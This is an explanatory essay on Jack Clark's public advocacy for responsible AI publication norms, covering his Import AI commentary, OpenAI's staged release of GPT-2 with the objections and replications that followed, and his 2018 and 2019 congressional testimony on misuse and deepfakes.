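# Jack Clark's public advocacy for responsible AI publication norms

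## Who Jack Clark is and what he asked of researchers in Import AI

Jack Clark is a former technology journalist who became policy director of the AI company OpenAI and later co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. While at OpenAI, he argued before Congress and in his weekly newsletter, Import AI, that AI researchers should consider before publishing how others could misuse their work to cause deliberate harm, such as fraud or propaganda. Publication norms are the expectations researchers share about what to publish, when, and after what checks. Around 2018, machine learning's norms strongly favoured publishing.

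### What publishing meant around 2018

A research group that had finished a project could release a paper, code, a dataset and model weights, and groups often released several of these at once. The paper described the method and results, often as a free preprint online. The code let other people run the method, and the dataset let them train on the same examples. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run and copy the model without repeating the training. When the self-driving car company nuTonomy released driving data from Boston and Singapore, Clark directed readers of *Import AI 140* to a paper, a site for browsing sample scenes, a code repository and a download page.

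This openness let researchers build on each other's results, collaborate, and quickly turn theory into applications. Brundage, Avin and colleagues acknowledged these benefits in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) before questioning the practice. They added that groups that did withhold something were usually protecting intellectual property or trying not to get scooped.

Weights matter more than the rest of a release because training takes most of the computing time. In early 2019 Clark described BioBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT that researchers in South Korea had trained further on biomedical text. The extra training took more than 20 days on eight high-end graphics processors, while adapting the finished model to a particular task could take as little as an hour on one. Someone with only the paper would have to repeat the extra training, but anyone with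 the weights, whether a biologist or a fraudster, could skip it.

A model's weights are a computer file. Once strangers have downloaded it, the developer can delete the original link but cannot delete the copies, switch them off or see what people do with them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can at least cut off an abusive customer. Clark and two of his colleagues at OpenAI, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, gave an interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2019. Brundage said that trained systems are easy to copy and that this matters for how a lab releases them.

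### From journalism to OpenAI

Clark says he covered distributed systems for the technology site The Register and then neural networks for Bloomberg, and describes himself as the world's only reporter on either beat. He then joined OpenAI as Strategy and Communications Director, a job he told his subscribers "basically entails explaining AI to the world". He still held that title in April 2018 but was policy director by February 2019. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called himself a translator who spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others about where the technology was heading. He complained that companies usually sent a policy specialist who had to confer with a technical specialist back at the office, and that neither side ended up well informed. He brought the same approach to researchers, nearly always asking them to explain something.

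### The first proposals on openness

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018, a year before OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2. Clark is third among its 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution. The paper grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford and surveys how criminals, states and others might use AI to attack computers, people and political life. It argues that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same systems and know-how serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and that researchers should consider this when deciding what to work on and which norms to follow.

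On publication they mostly asked questions. Brundage and colleagues wondered whether it might be right "to abstain from or merely delay publishing of some findings" for security reasons, as computer security researchers do when they keep a software flaw quiet until the developer has had a chance to fix it. They suggested studying several mechanisms:

- Pre-publication risk assessment, in which someone judges how open a result in a sensitive area should be before it appears.
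- Central access, in which customers use a capability through a provider's service and never receive the technical details.
- Selective sharing, in which only organisations that meet set criteria, such as good information security, receive certain results.

The authors hedged each of these. They wrote that risk assessment might be premature, and that central access might stop working as computing power spread and more people could build the tools themselves. They doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully work on its own, since compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted, but they thought a mix of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. They also said that companies should not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and that anyone who withholds work should state the reasons publicly so that others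 can judge them.

The 26-author report may not reflect Clark's opinion on every point. OpenAI's announcement *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), which he wrote with his colleagues Michael Page and Dario Amodei, is closer to his own voice. It lists risk assessments "for certain bits of research" and sharing among a small set of trusted organisations as potential solutions. These proposals are a little firmer than the open questions in the report, but still far from a policy.

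Two months later, on 18 April, Clark raised the subject with a House subcommittee on information technology. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) has sections on ethics, the workforce and the measurement of AI progress. In the ethics section, he described deepfakes, AI-made videos that put one person's face on another's body, and warned that the same technique could be used on politicians. He also wrote that there was no indication deepfakes had directly harmed anyone, which seems inconsistent with his own description of celebrities' faces pasted into pornographic films. He argued that traditional controls do not seem to fit AI because it is software that spreads widely, runs on ordinary hardware and has developers all over the world. Preventing misuse would therefore depend on developers' own norms. He said they should "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially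 repurposed for negative uses" and look at their contributions with an "adversary mindset", as a prospective attacker would.

Clark did not say how a developer who had thought twice should then decide. His testimony gives no test for what counts as trivially repurposed and does not mention the risk assessments he had helped propose in February. On ethics, he recommended more dialogue between researchers and government, and a workshop he offered to help organise. His evidence that norms work is not especially strong. He pointed to research on bias, where public criticism had usually led operators to adjust their systems. Those operators could do so because they still ran the systems, but nobody can adjust the copies of a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

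Clark attached OpenAI's newly published statement of principles, its charter, to the testimony. In the charter, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which at that point included publishing most of its research. It expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This forecast was his employer's and included no date or threshold. Clark's own contribution was to present the charter as a model, as he wanted it to become normal for private companies to commit publicly to standards.

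### Import AI and its running commentary

Clark wrote Import AI in his spare time, so its opinions are his own even though a regular section carried OpenAI's news. He describes its purpose as making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. In April 2018 it had more than ten thousand expert readers, according to the witness biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) posted for his hearing. A typical issue contains short write-ups of new papers, datasets and news, followed by a piece of science fiction. Many of the write-ups close with a comment labelled "Why this matters" or "Why it matters", where Clark gives his own view. From the summer of 2018, many issues also had an "AI Policy" section by Matthew van der Merwe. Clark lightly edited it, but the judgements in it are van der Merwe's.

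Clark preferred "omni-use" to "dual-use" because AI has far more than two uses. In *Import AI #99* (June 2018), he applied the word to DeepPhish, a system that security researchers had built to generate fraudulent web addresses. It raised the share that evaded automated detectors from 0.69% to 20.90%. Clark observed that the same components can catch phishing or produce it, but he did not ask whether or how the researchers should have published the system.

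He was much sharper that month about Deep Video Portraits, a method for making a person in a video copy someone else's head movements, expressions and gaze. The researchers had demonstrated it by transferring Barack Obama's expressions onto Vladimir Putin, and wrote about applications such as dubbing films. Clark titled his complaint "An astonishing absence of consideration". A week later he wrote about a drone system meant to spot people punching, stabbing or shooting one another in a crowd. Its makers had trained it on about 2,000 images of volunteers acting out violence, rather badly in his view, and planned to try it at a music festival in India. The paper did not discuss how a government might use the system to repress people. Clark wrote that researchers should confront these questions "within the research itself, rather than afterwards following public criticism".

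In the 30 July 2018 issue of *Import AI*, Clark (2018) covered a proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht to change peer review so that it encourages scientists to discuss how others might abuse their work. Hecht argued that disclosing a harm also announces a new problem for somebody to solve. Clark put the item first in the issue and used only Hecht's words for the "Why it matters" comment, which suggests sympathy but is not quite an endorsement. In early 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement of broader impacts, and researchers disagreed about whether it would do any good.

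The CityFlow dataset is the clearest case of Clark asking for this kind of discussion. It contains about three hours of video from 40 cameras at 10 road intersections, for training software to follow vehicles from one camera to the next. Tang, Naphade and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *CityFlow* as a contribution to managing urban traffic. Writing around the start of April 2019, Clark agreed that it would help with traffic, but added that police and intelligence services would use it too. He wrote that "it would be nice to see some discussion within the paper" about surveillance. This was a mild request, and he did not suggest that the team should have restricted or withheld the footage.

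In *Import AI 150*, published in June 2019, Clark praised a paper for its prominent discussion of ethics, which he wanted from researchers. The paper presented a tool that changes what a speaker says in a video when someone edits the transcript. Viewers took the altered clips for real about 60% of the time, against roughly 82% for untouched ones. The researchers admitted that bad actors could use such tools to slander people, and they called for clear labelling and better forensics. Clark saw this kind of acknowledgement as a step towards "new community norms around publication". His reaction to Deep Video Portraits a year earlier suggests that candour about the risk made the difference, since both projects had made it easier to put words or expressions on someone else's face.

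### Discussing misuse and withholding work

When Clark commented on restrictions, he tended to side with openness. In early 2019 IBM released annotations of a million photographs of faces, but only to people who filled in a form stating their affiliation and purpose. Clark found it a little disappointing that IBM didn't explain the restriction. He guessed that IBM wanted both to prevent abuse and to satisfy its lawyers, and wrote to the company, which told him that part of the reason was respect for the rights of the people pictured. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had similarly asked those who limit openness to explain why.

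In February 2019 Clark approved of a US Senate bill against malicious deepfakes. Offenders would have faced up to two years in prison, or up to ten if the fake could be expected to affect politics or facilitate violence. Clark thought it sensible to punish people who do bad things, and was relieved that the bill left basic research alone. He also welcomed Google's decision to give thousands of synthetic spoken phrases, in 68 artificial voices, to a competition for detecting fake audio, because he thought it valuable for technology companies to discuss the side effects of what they build. He was less sure about detection as a remedy, because generators improve in response to better detectors and he could not see the two reaching a stable balance.

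The case for withholding some tools is stronger if detection may fail, and in August 2019 Clark came closer to making it. *FSGAN*, a paper on a face-swapping system, argued that publishing such technology is of paramount importance because it spurs work on detection and compels lawmakers to act. In *Import AI 161*, Clark accepted the point about detection but thought that, without a plan to brief lawmakers, publication would probably just take them by surprise. He was asking researchers for more than a paragraph on ethics, since someone would have to do the briefing, but he was not asking them to withhold the system.

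Clark did not press the point consistently. The issue in which he praised the video editors also covered a survey of software for re-identifying vehicles, work closely related to CityFlow. He wrote that deep learning was irrevocably changing surveillance, but he asked nothing of the researchers. Two issues earlier, he had named terrorists among the people who might benefit from a drone-racing dataset, and he asked nothing of its makers either. In September, Clark (2019) reported in *Import AI 165* on a website offering 100,000 free computer-generated faces. He approved of the creators' statement that the 69 models they photographed had consented, and he worried about the pay of human photographers. He did not mention that untraceable faces might suit people who run fake accounts. A handful of issues cannot establish how often he raised misuse, but they show a recurring concern that he applied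 unevenly.

Clark did not ask a research group to withhold a paper, dataset or model in any of these cases. Asking authors to discuss misuse is a much weaker demand. A page on possible abuses takes an afternoon to write and leaves the code as available to a stalker as before. Any benefit comes through other readers, such as a legislator who gets some warning or a researcher who starts work on a defence. Withholding limits what an attacker can get, at least until another group rebuilds the work, but it also stops honest researchers from checking and extending it. Even while berating the Deep Video Portraits researchers, Clark had conceded in a parenthesis that controlling the spread of such a technology would be extremely difficult, might not be practical and could harm science. His congressional testimony had gone further in principle, since a developer who thinks twice before releasing something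 may decide not to release it. In February 2019 OpenAI made that decision about GPT-2, and Clark had to defend it.

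## Defending the decision to hold back GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, is a language model, a program that can write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the company's previous model. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. Given an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report and invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Good samples usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

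Clark and six colleagues wrote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which named four malicious uses they could foresee: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

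In its announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear there. The press was less restrained. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian's ended with "Brace for the robot apocalypse". MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) kept closer to the misuses OpenAI had listed.

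OpenAI had reasons besides the risk of misuse for withholding GPT-2. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane quotes a senior OpenAI employee under a pseudonym. The employee recalled staff playing with the model during 2018 and wondering whether they had made deepfakes for text. Withholding it was also partly symbolic, because they wanted to start changing publication norms before more powerful models made the change urgent. In January 2019, Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications of a related system, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject first.

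### Staged release and the research partners

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in a May update, which Clark also co-wrote. Staged release meant publishing a family of models gradually, from smallest to largest, so that people could study each one and the company could look for misuse before releasing the next.

| 2019 | Largest public version of GPT-2 | Published around the same time |
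|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on release and social impact, a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a stronger detector |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

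In May OpenAI reasoned that the second model carried more risk than the first but much less than the largest, and that many groups could already train something like it. It also considered demand for beneficial uses and any signs of misuse so far. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans, but it gave no figure for how much misuse that would take.

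Partnership-based release gave four outside institutions access to the larger models in the meantime. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, generated text through a secure interface, or both.

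The agreement was fairly strict. A partner could use the model only for an approved project, could not share it, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. This gave OpenAI a veto over outside research on its own model. Each agreement took long negotiation, and every extra partner made a leak more likely. A leak undermined a later attempt at staged release in 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

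### The leaky lawn mower

Clark defended the decision on release day in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded with Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell. He compared OpenAI to a company that has built a lawn mower and knows that it sometimes drops a bit of oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers, he said, would not lead their press strategy with "we've made a slightly leaky mower", but OpenAI had more or less done so. He said journalists thought that the downsides of AI got too little coverage. His hypothesis was that a better discussion might follow if OpenAI offered them a downside to write about and a person who would talk about it.

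Clark's comparison explains the publicity better than the withholding, since the manufacturer in his story is still selling the mower. The mower's leak is also a defect, whereas the misuses on OpenAI's list, such as propaganda, could happen with GPT-2 working exactly as designed.

His colleagues made different arguments. Brundage pointed out that researchers had withheld models and code before, but said OpenAI was doing something new by withholding explicitly because of possible misuse and explaining itself in public, in an attempt to establish a norm for AI labs. He also worried about scale, because GPT-2 could write coherent text much faster than any person. Askell argued that OpenAI was being honest about its discomfort with releasing the model, which let people who disagreed see roughly how it had reached its decision.

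In *Import AI 134*, Clark wrote that the release had started a "fairly significant and robust discussion" about GPT-2, publication norms and how to deal with the media. He did not say how he would judge whether the discussion was better, so his hypothesis remained hard to test. He had also spent three or four days in the middle of a Twitter argument, which made him more sympathetic to articles about what heavy use of the site does to mental health.

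### Objections and replies

The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar, one of Clark's opponents on Twitter, accused OpenAI of using claims of danger as clickbait. Clark answered that the company was worried about people using the technology to impersonate others or fabricate news. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton described the exchange in an essay carried by Zeus News and thought both sides might be partly right. He wrote that OpenAI's concern could be sincere, but that the company had a history of using its blog to publicize immature work, and he suspected OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reported that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they hold their stories until a set time, but called this normal practice.

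Clark had effectively conceded on the podcast that OpenAI wanted attention. The dispute was over whether that attention would do any good. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had hoped to stimulate discussion and buy time, Lipton replied that a "PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious conversation about malicious use. Jeremy Howard was more favourable in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He had helped develop the methods behind such models and had warned about their misuse for some time, but every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by what OpenAI showed, and he thought people had recognised the problem only when they saw what was possible.

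Critics also said that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others would soon rebuild it. Lipton expected similar work within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong labs. Howard noted that OpenAI's earlier model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and estimated that one with ten times the parameters might take a month on 80. Renting those would cost around $50,000, he calculated, and trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to house them for about $20,000.

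OpenAI had anticipated this objection. In the announcement, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and said it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. Howard agreed that a delay of a couple of months was worth having, and compared it to the warning period that computer security researchers allow before publishing a flaw. But he thought the delay would restrict the wrong people, because a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the small organisations that might help defend against it could not.

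The strongest argument about academic access was that researchers outside OpenAI could not fully check its results or look for weaknesses in the largest model. Howard believed that defenders would need the same tools as attackers. OpenAI responded with the smaller models, sample outputs and partnerships with only four groups. Shevlane considered this a limited role for outside researchers, most of whom had to wait for the public releases. Howard's conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the full model was, "Frankly, I don't know."

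The remaining complaint was that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points. Lipton, who had built a text generator in 2015 that faked product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, accepted that such systems posed some risk but did not think GPT-2 was special. However, a small gain on a prediction test is little indication of whether readers will believe the text, which researchers could measure.

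### The evidence gathered during the delay

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) collected the results. Clark is the third listed author. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, so the paper is largely the company's assessment of its own decision, with appendices by some of OpenAI's partners.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In one experiment, GPT-2 continued a New York Times article and a person picked the most readable results. Readers judged these stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles. Someone who discarded the weaker results could therefore already fool many readers.

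Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the 355-million and 774-million models was statistically significant, but the difference between the 774-million and full models was not.

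If these scores are a fair guide to misuse, most of the extra risk came with the August release, and holding back the last model until November prevented fairly little. The scores are only a rough guide, because the stories all concerned one event and readers can find an article credible without changing their minds or votes. The researchers worried more about how readily readers explained away mistakes. One reader did notice a story's claim that the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. But even among those who suspected fake news, nobody said they thought the author was a machine.

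Software was better at spotting GPT-2, but probably not good enough. OpenAI's first detector, which relied on the frequency of words and word pairs, correctly classified 88% of samples in a test with the smallest model and 74% with the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector released in November reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 posts on a website with a million genuine ones. Attackers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a narrower set of texts.

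Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, Islamist and far-right extremist writing, then compared the vocabulary and topics of the four models. Each model quickly picked up the language of its sources, and its output was mostly consistent with the ideology, although the far-right model's text at one point called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of the fine-tuned models' output. But it almost never mislabelled human writing, so the researchers argued that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

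This was good evidence that extremists could use GPT-2, but OpenAI found little sign that they were doing so. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report some discussion of misuse there, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse. They could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The low level of misuse could mean that the delay had worked or that the danger had always been small, and OpenAI had no comparison that would distinguish the two.

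The monitoring produced an awkward result for Clark's press strategy, because publicity about possible misuse had apparently reached some of the people who might attempt it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* attributed the talk of misuse to media attention after the February announcement, and reported that the talk had declined by the middle of May.

### Who rebuilt GPT-2, and why

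By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several groups had published their work or were about to, and Shevlane interviewed some of the people who did this work.

GROVER, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, came first, in late May. Its makers trained it specifically to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They initially kept the largest versions off the internet but sent them to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, vetted applicants only by searching for their names on Google. He told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", since defenders would be unprepared when an adversary built a better generator. He held back the largest versions partly to avoid annoying colleagues who disagreed.

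In June 2019, the month Clark described GPT-2 to Congress, a German undergraduate named Connor Leahy announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Leahy distrusted authority and assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also appealed to him: "It was much cooler to do something scary." Clark later concluded that slow release had itself provoked replication, and Leahy is a fairly clear example.

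Within a day of Leahy's email to OpenAI, Clark and some of GPT-2's creators were on a call with him. Clark was understanding and described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, including Russia's social media campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing. Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, told him that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but that labs needed a norm of caution before they built much more dangerous systems. Leahy agreed immediately and kept the model private. The case for a norm, which Brundage had also made on the podcast, persuaded him after Clark's warnings about GPT-2 itself had not. Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than the original. In an *Addendum* he admitted to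 "several rookie mistakes" in testing it, including letting training and test data mix.

In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released OpenGPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed slightly worse than the original on most tests. They wanted to show that replication was too easy for staged release to work. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and let users specify the style of the text, such as posts from a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. Its researchers argued that release would help others check their results and study defences, and that scientists could not adequately govern misuse by restraining themselves. They consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, but did not consult OpenAI's policy team.

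All four projects used Google's cloud computers. Google gave Leahy free computing that he estimated was worth about $43,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, also free, although Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000. He thought Google wanted to advertise its AI chips against NVIDIA's. He also said Google's team asked the students to release the model quietly after seeing how much attention Leahy attracted. Google had a commercial reason to help people build these models while OpenAI was trying to slow their spread.

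Shevlane calls staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. Some of that delay depended on other companies holding back too. Hugging Face, which developed conversational software, kept its larger model private until OpenAI released its own, partly because it thought releasing first would be unfair after borrowing so much from GPT-2. AI21, an Israeli company, did the same out of respect for its colleagues, even though it considered the fake-news risk overemphasised. NVIDIA published the code for a much larger model but not the weights. A senior OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad press, which would support Clark's strategy, but this is OpenAI's account of NVIDIA's motives.

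OpenAI also tried to get companies to agree on a general rule. In March 2019 it and the Partnership on AI hosted a dinner where researchers and corporate managers discussed whether labs should include a check for malicious uses in their pre-publication reviews. The guests did not agree. One of them, who had recently designed the review process at a major company's lab, left keen to look into adding such a check.

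## The June 2019 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee

Clark testified to the House Intelligence Committee about OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 on 13 June 2019, a month after the company released the second of the model's four versions. *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'* (Beavers, 2019) described the hearing as one of the first in Congress specifically on deepfakes. Three weeks earlier, Facebook had refused to remove a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seemed to slur her words. *'Deepfakes,' manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (Associated Press, 2019) reported that a fake video of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spread on Instagram the day before the hearing. In the video, made by two artists, he appeared to gloat about controlling billions of people's data.

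The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, had worried during the 2016 election that Russia would mix forged documents with the real ones it had stolen. The official transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), records his fears for 2020: a foreign state might fake a video of a candidate taking a bribe, a hacker might invent a conversation between two world leaders, or a troll farm might use text generators to flood social media with false news. He also raised the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when the public can no longer tell what is real and they can easily dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

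Of the four witnesses, only Clark used his opening statement to discuss how researchers release their work. Another witness, David Doermann, had run the media forensics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, wanted Congress to make social media companies' immunity from lawsuits depend on reasonable moderation. Clint Watts, who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, wanted a law to stop US officials from creating or distributing fake content.

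### Tools that were already in circulation

Clark began his written testimony with what he called an "uncomfortable truth". He said that synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI generates or alters, would cause worse problems, and that few technical remedies would work on their own. People would have to distrust digital media unless a trustworthy source vouched for it. Such distrust is close to the conditions in which Schiff's liars would prosper, and Clark himself linked suspicion of government footage in Gabon to an attempted coup there.

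Clark explained that faking media mostly means converting one kind of data into another, for example by making one person's voice sound like someone else's. The same operation helps a translation system speak and helps engineers design bridges or custom-fitted medical devices. A developer needed only a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. While preparing the testimony, Clark and his colleagues found free online notebooks for training deepfake systems in a web browser, as well as a larger number of open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also found commercial services but did not look into them closely because there were so many free options.

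Clark gave three reasons why the tools had spread so widely. AI developers had a "general bias" towards open source, they had only begun to discuss norms for responsible disclosure, and the technology had many other uses. So he was telling Congress that his own field's publishing habits were part of the problem. But he wrote that controlling the spread of AI capabilities is "difficult-by-default", and new norms could only affect whatever researchers built next.

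### The argument from uncertainty

GPT-2 was Clark's example of such a system. Before the release, OpenAI's staff found that when they prompted the model with text in the style of a news story, it was more likely to continue in that style. This added to their worries about misuse, but they did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat or how to weigh that threat against the model's value to other scientists.

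OpenAI decided to be cautious anyway. Clark said it wanted to start a conversation among AI researchers about publication norms, and to try some out to learn how they might develop. He described staged release and private partnerships as prototypes of new norms, which the company was "seeking to evangelize".

Uncertainty alone does not justify a delay, because researchers are uncertain about the effects of almost everything they publish, and the benefits of release can be as hard to measure as the harms. Clark's argument is stronger if one adds that a lab can end a delay at any time but cannot take back a published model. Waiting then makes sense if it is likely to produce information that could change the decision and does not do too much harm in the meantime.

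GPT-2 only partly met these conditions. OpenAI could monitor the smaller versions while its partners studied the larger ones, but nobody could observe how criminals would misuse a model until they had it. The delay also disadvantaged outside researchers, and it became less useful each time another group rebuilt the model.

Clark wrote that OpenAI was considering further releases and would publish its thinking in August, but he did not tell the committee what evidence would end the delay. Without a test agreed in advance, almost any finding could support more waiting, since misuse of a small model would suggest that the large one was dangerous, and no misuse would suggest that staged release was working. OpenAI could have said beforehand how much more convincing the next model would have to be, or how poorly detectors would have to perform, for it to hold back. It could also have promised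 to release a model once somebody else published an equivalent. The company later collected evidence on all of these points, but it had not committed to acting on any particular result.

### What Clark asked for

Most of Clark's proposals were requests for money, information or voluntary action:

- Continuous studies of how other fields anticipate misuse, with workshops to bring their researchers together with AI researchers and officials. He suggested gene editing, nuclear weapons and materials, hypersonics, and gain-of-function research, in which biologists give organisms new or stronger abilities.
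- Shared measures of how convincing synthetic media is and how well software can recognise it, and a permanent group of experts in government to track AI progress.
- Long-term funding for detection, including research on whether detectors can keep an edge over the systems that generate fakes.
- Labels on social media that confirm when a picture came straight from a phone's sensors or warn that its origin is unknown, and editing software that can export a log of changes.
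- Private sharing of large generators and detectors among social media platforms and news organisations, so that they could prepare for new kinds of fakes.
- Public education about AI for children and adults, for which he cited a free online course from Finland.

Only the studies and workshops dealt directly with publication norms, and Clark did not say what he expected AI researchers to learn from the other fields. Nuclear research is an awkward model for AI. Governments can guard uranium, but Clark had just told the committee that a desktop computer was enough to develop synthetic media. Gene editing may be a closer model, since much of its danger also comes from knowledge and fairly accessible equipment.

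Clark's proposal on measurement would have helped with part of the problem OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. Asked how good these systems were and how well software could spot their output, he wrote, "The short answer to this question is: we don't know!" With standard tests, a lab could have measured whether its new model was much more convincing than those already available, though it would still have been uncertain how many people intended to misuse the model.

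Clark did not ask for legal limits on what researchers could publish, or for a licence or compulsory review before publication. He suspected that society would eventually want to consider "large-scale regulation", but thought the priority for now was to give people better information about the media they consumed. He often preferred to act on the systems around the technology, suggesting, for example, that making phone numbers harder to fake would help stop fraudsters from using cloned voices in telephone scams. He had welcomed a Senate bill against malicious deepfakes in February, but did not ask the committee for anything similar.

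He also appended suggestions from an informal survey of the AI community. By the time he filed, 25 people from industry, academia and other professions, including journalism, had replied. Respondents often said that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive because it has so many beneficial uses. They also favoured watermarks, shared systems for authenticating data, and efforts to reduce the incentives for bad actors.

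Clark did not report how many people held each view, whom he had approached or what he had asked them. Even a random sample of 25 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and the respondents were volunteers, many of whom presumably had an interest in keeping their own work unregulated. The survey is a reasonable source of ideas but provides almost no evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. None of the themes he listed concerned holding back research, although he presented them as only some of those that came up.

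### What he told the committee in person

Clark's spoken remarks on publication were brief. In the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, he says that "science runs on openness" and that this must continue, but that researchers need to consider different ways of releasing technology and talking to people about it before they release it. He did not mention GPT-2 by name or explain staged release.

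The best opportunity to say more came when Representative Chris Stewart asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source, given the potential for harm. Doermann said they absolutely should, because adversaries would learn the techniques anyway and people needed tools to make their own judgements. He cited DARPA's forensics programme, which he had deliberately kept open. This is a better argument for publishing detectors than for publishing the software that makes the fakes, though Doermann pointed out that both rely on the same technology. Stewart accepted the answer "with some hesitation" and used his last ten seconds to ask how to prepare people for a world of deception, a question Citron answered.

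Clark did not speak during this exchange, although he was the witness whose employer was withholding a model. Stewart had asked the whole panel and time was short, so Clark's silence reveals little about his opinion. But as a result, the committee heard only the case for openness when a member finally asked about publication.

Clark brought up measurement several times. Representative Brad Wenstrup said the Wright brothers had surely not imagined someone flying an aeroplane into a building. Clark answered that people in AI all think they are the Wright brothers, and that it is hard to work out the wider effects of what they build. He had scolded researchers in Import AI for not discussing such effects, but at the hearing he proposed that a third party measure the technology's progress so that others could anticipate those effects.

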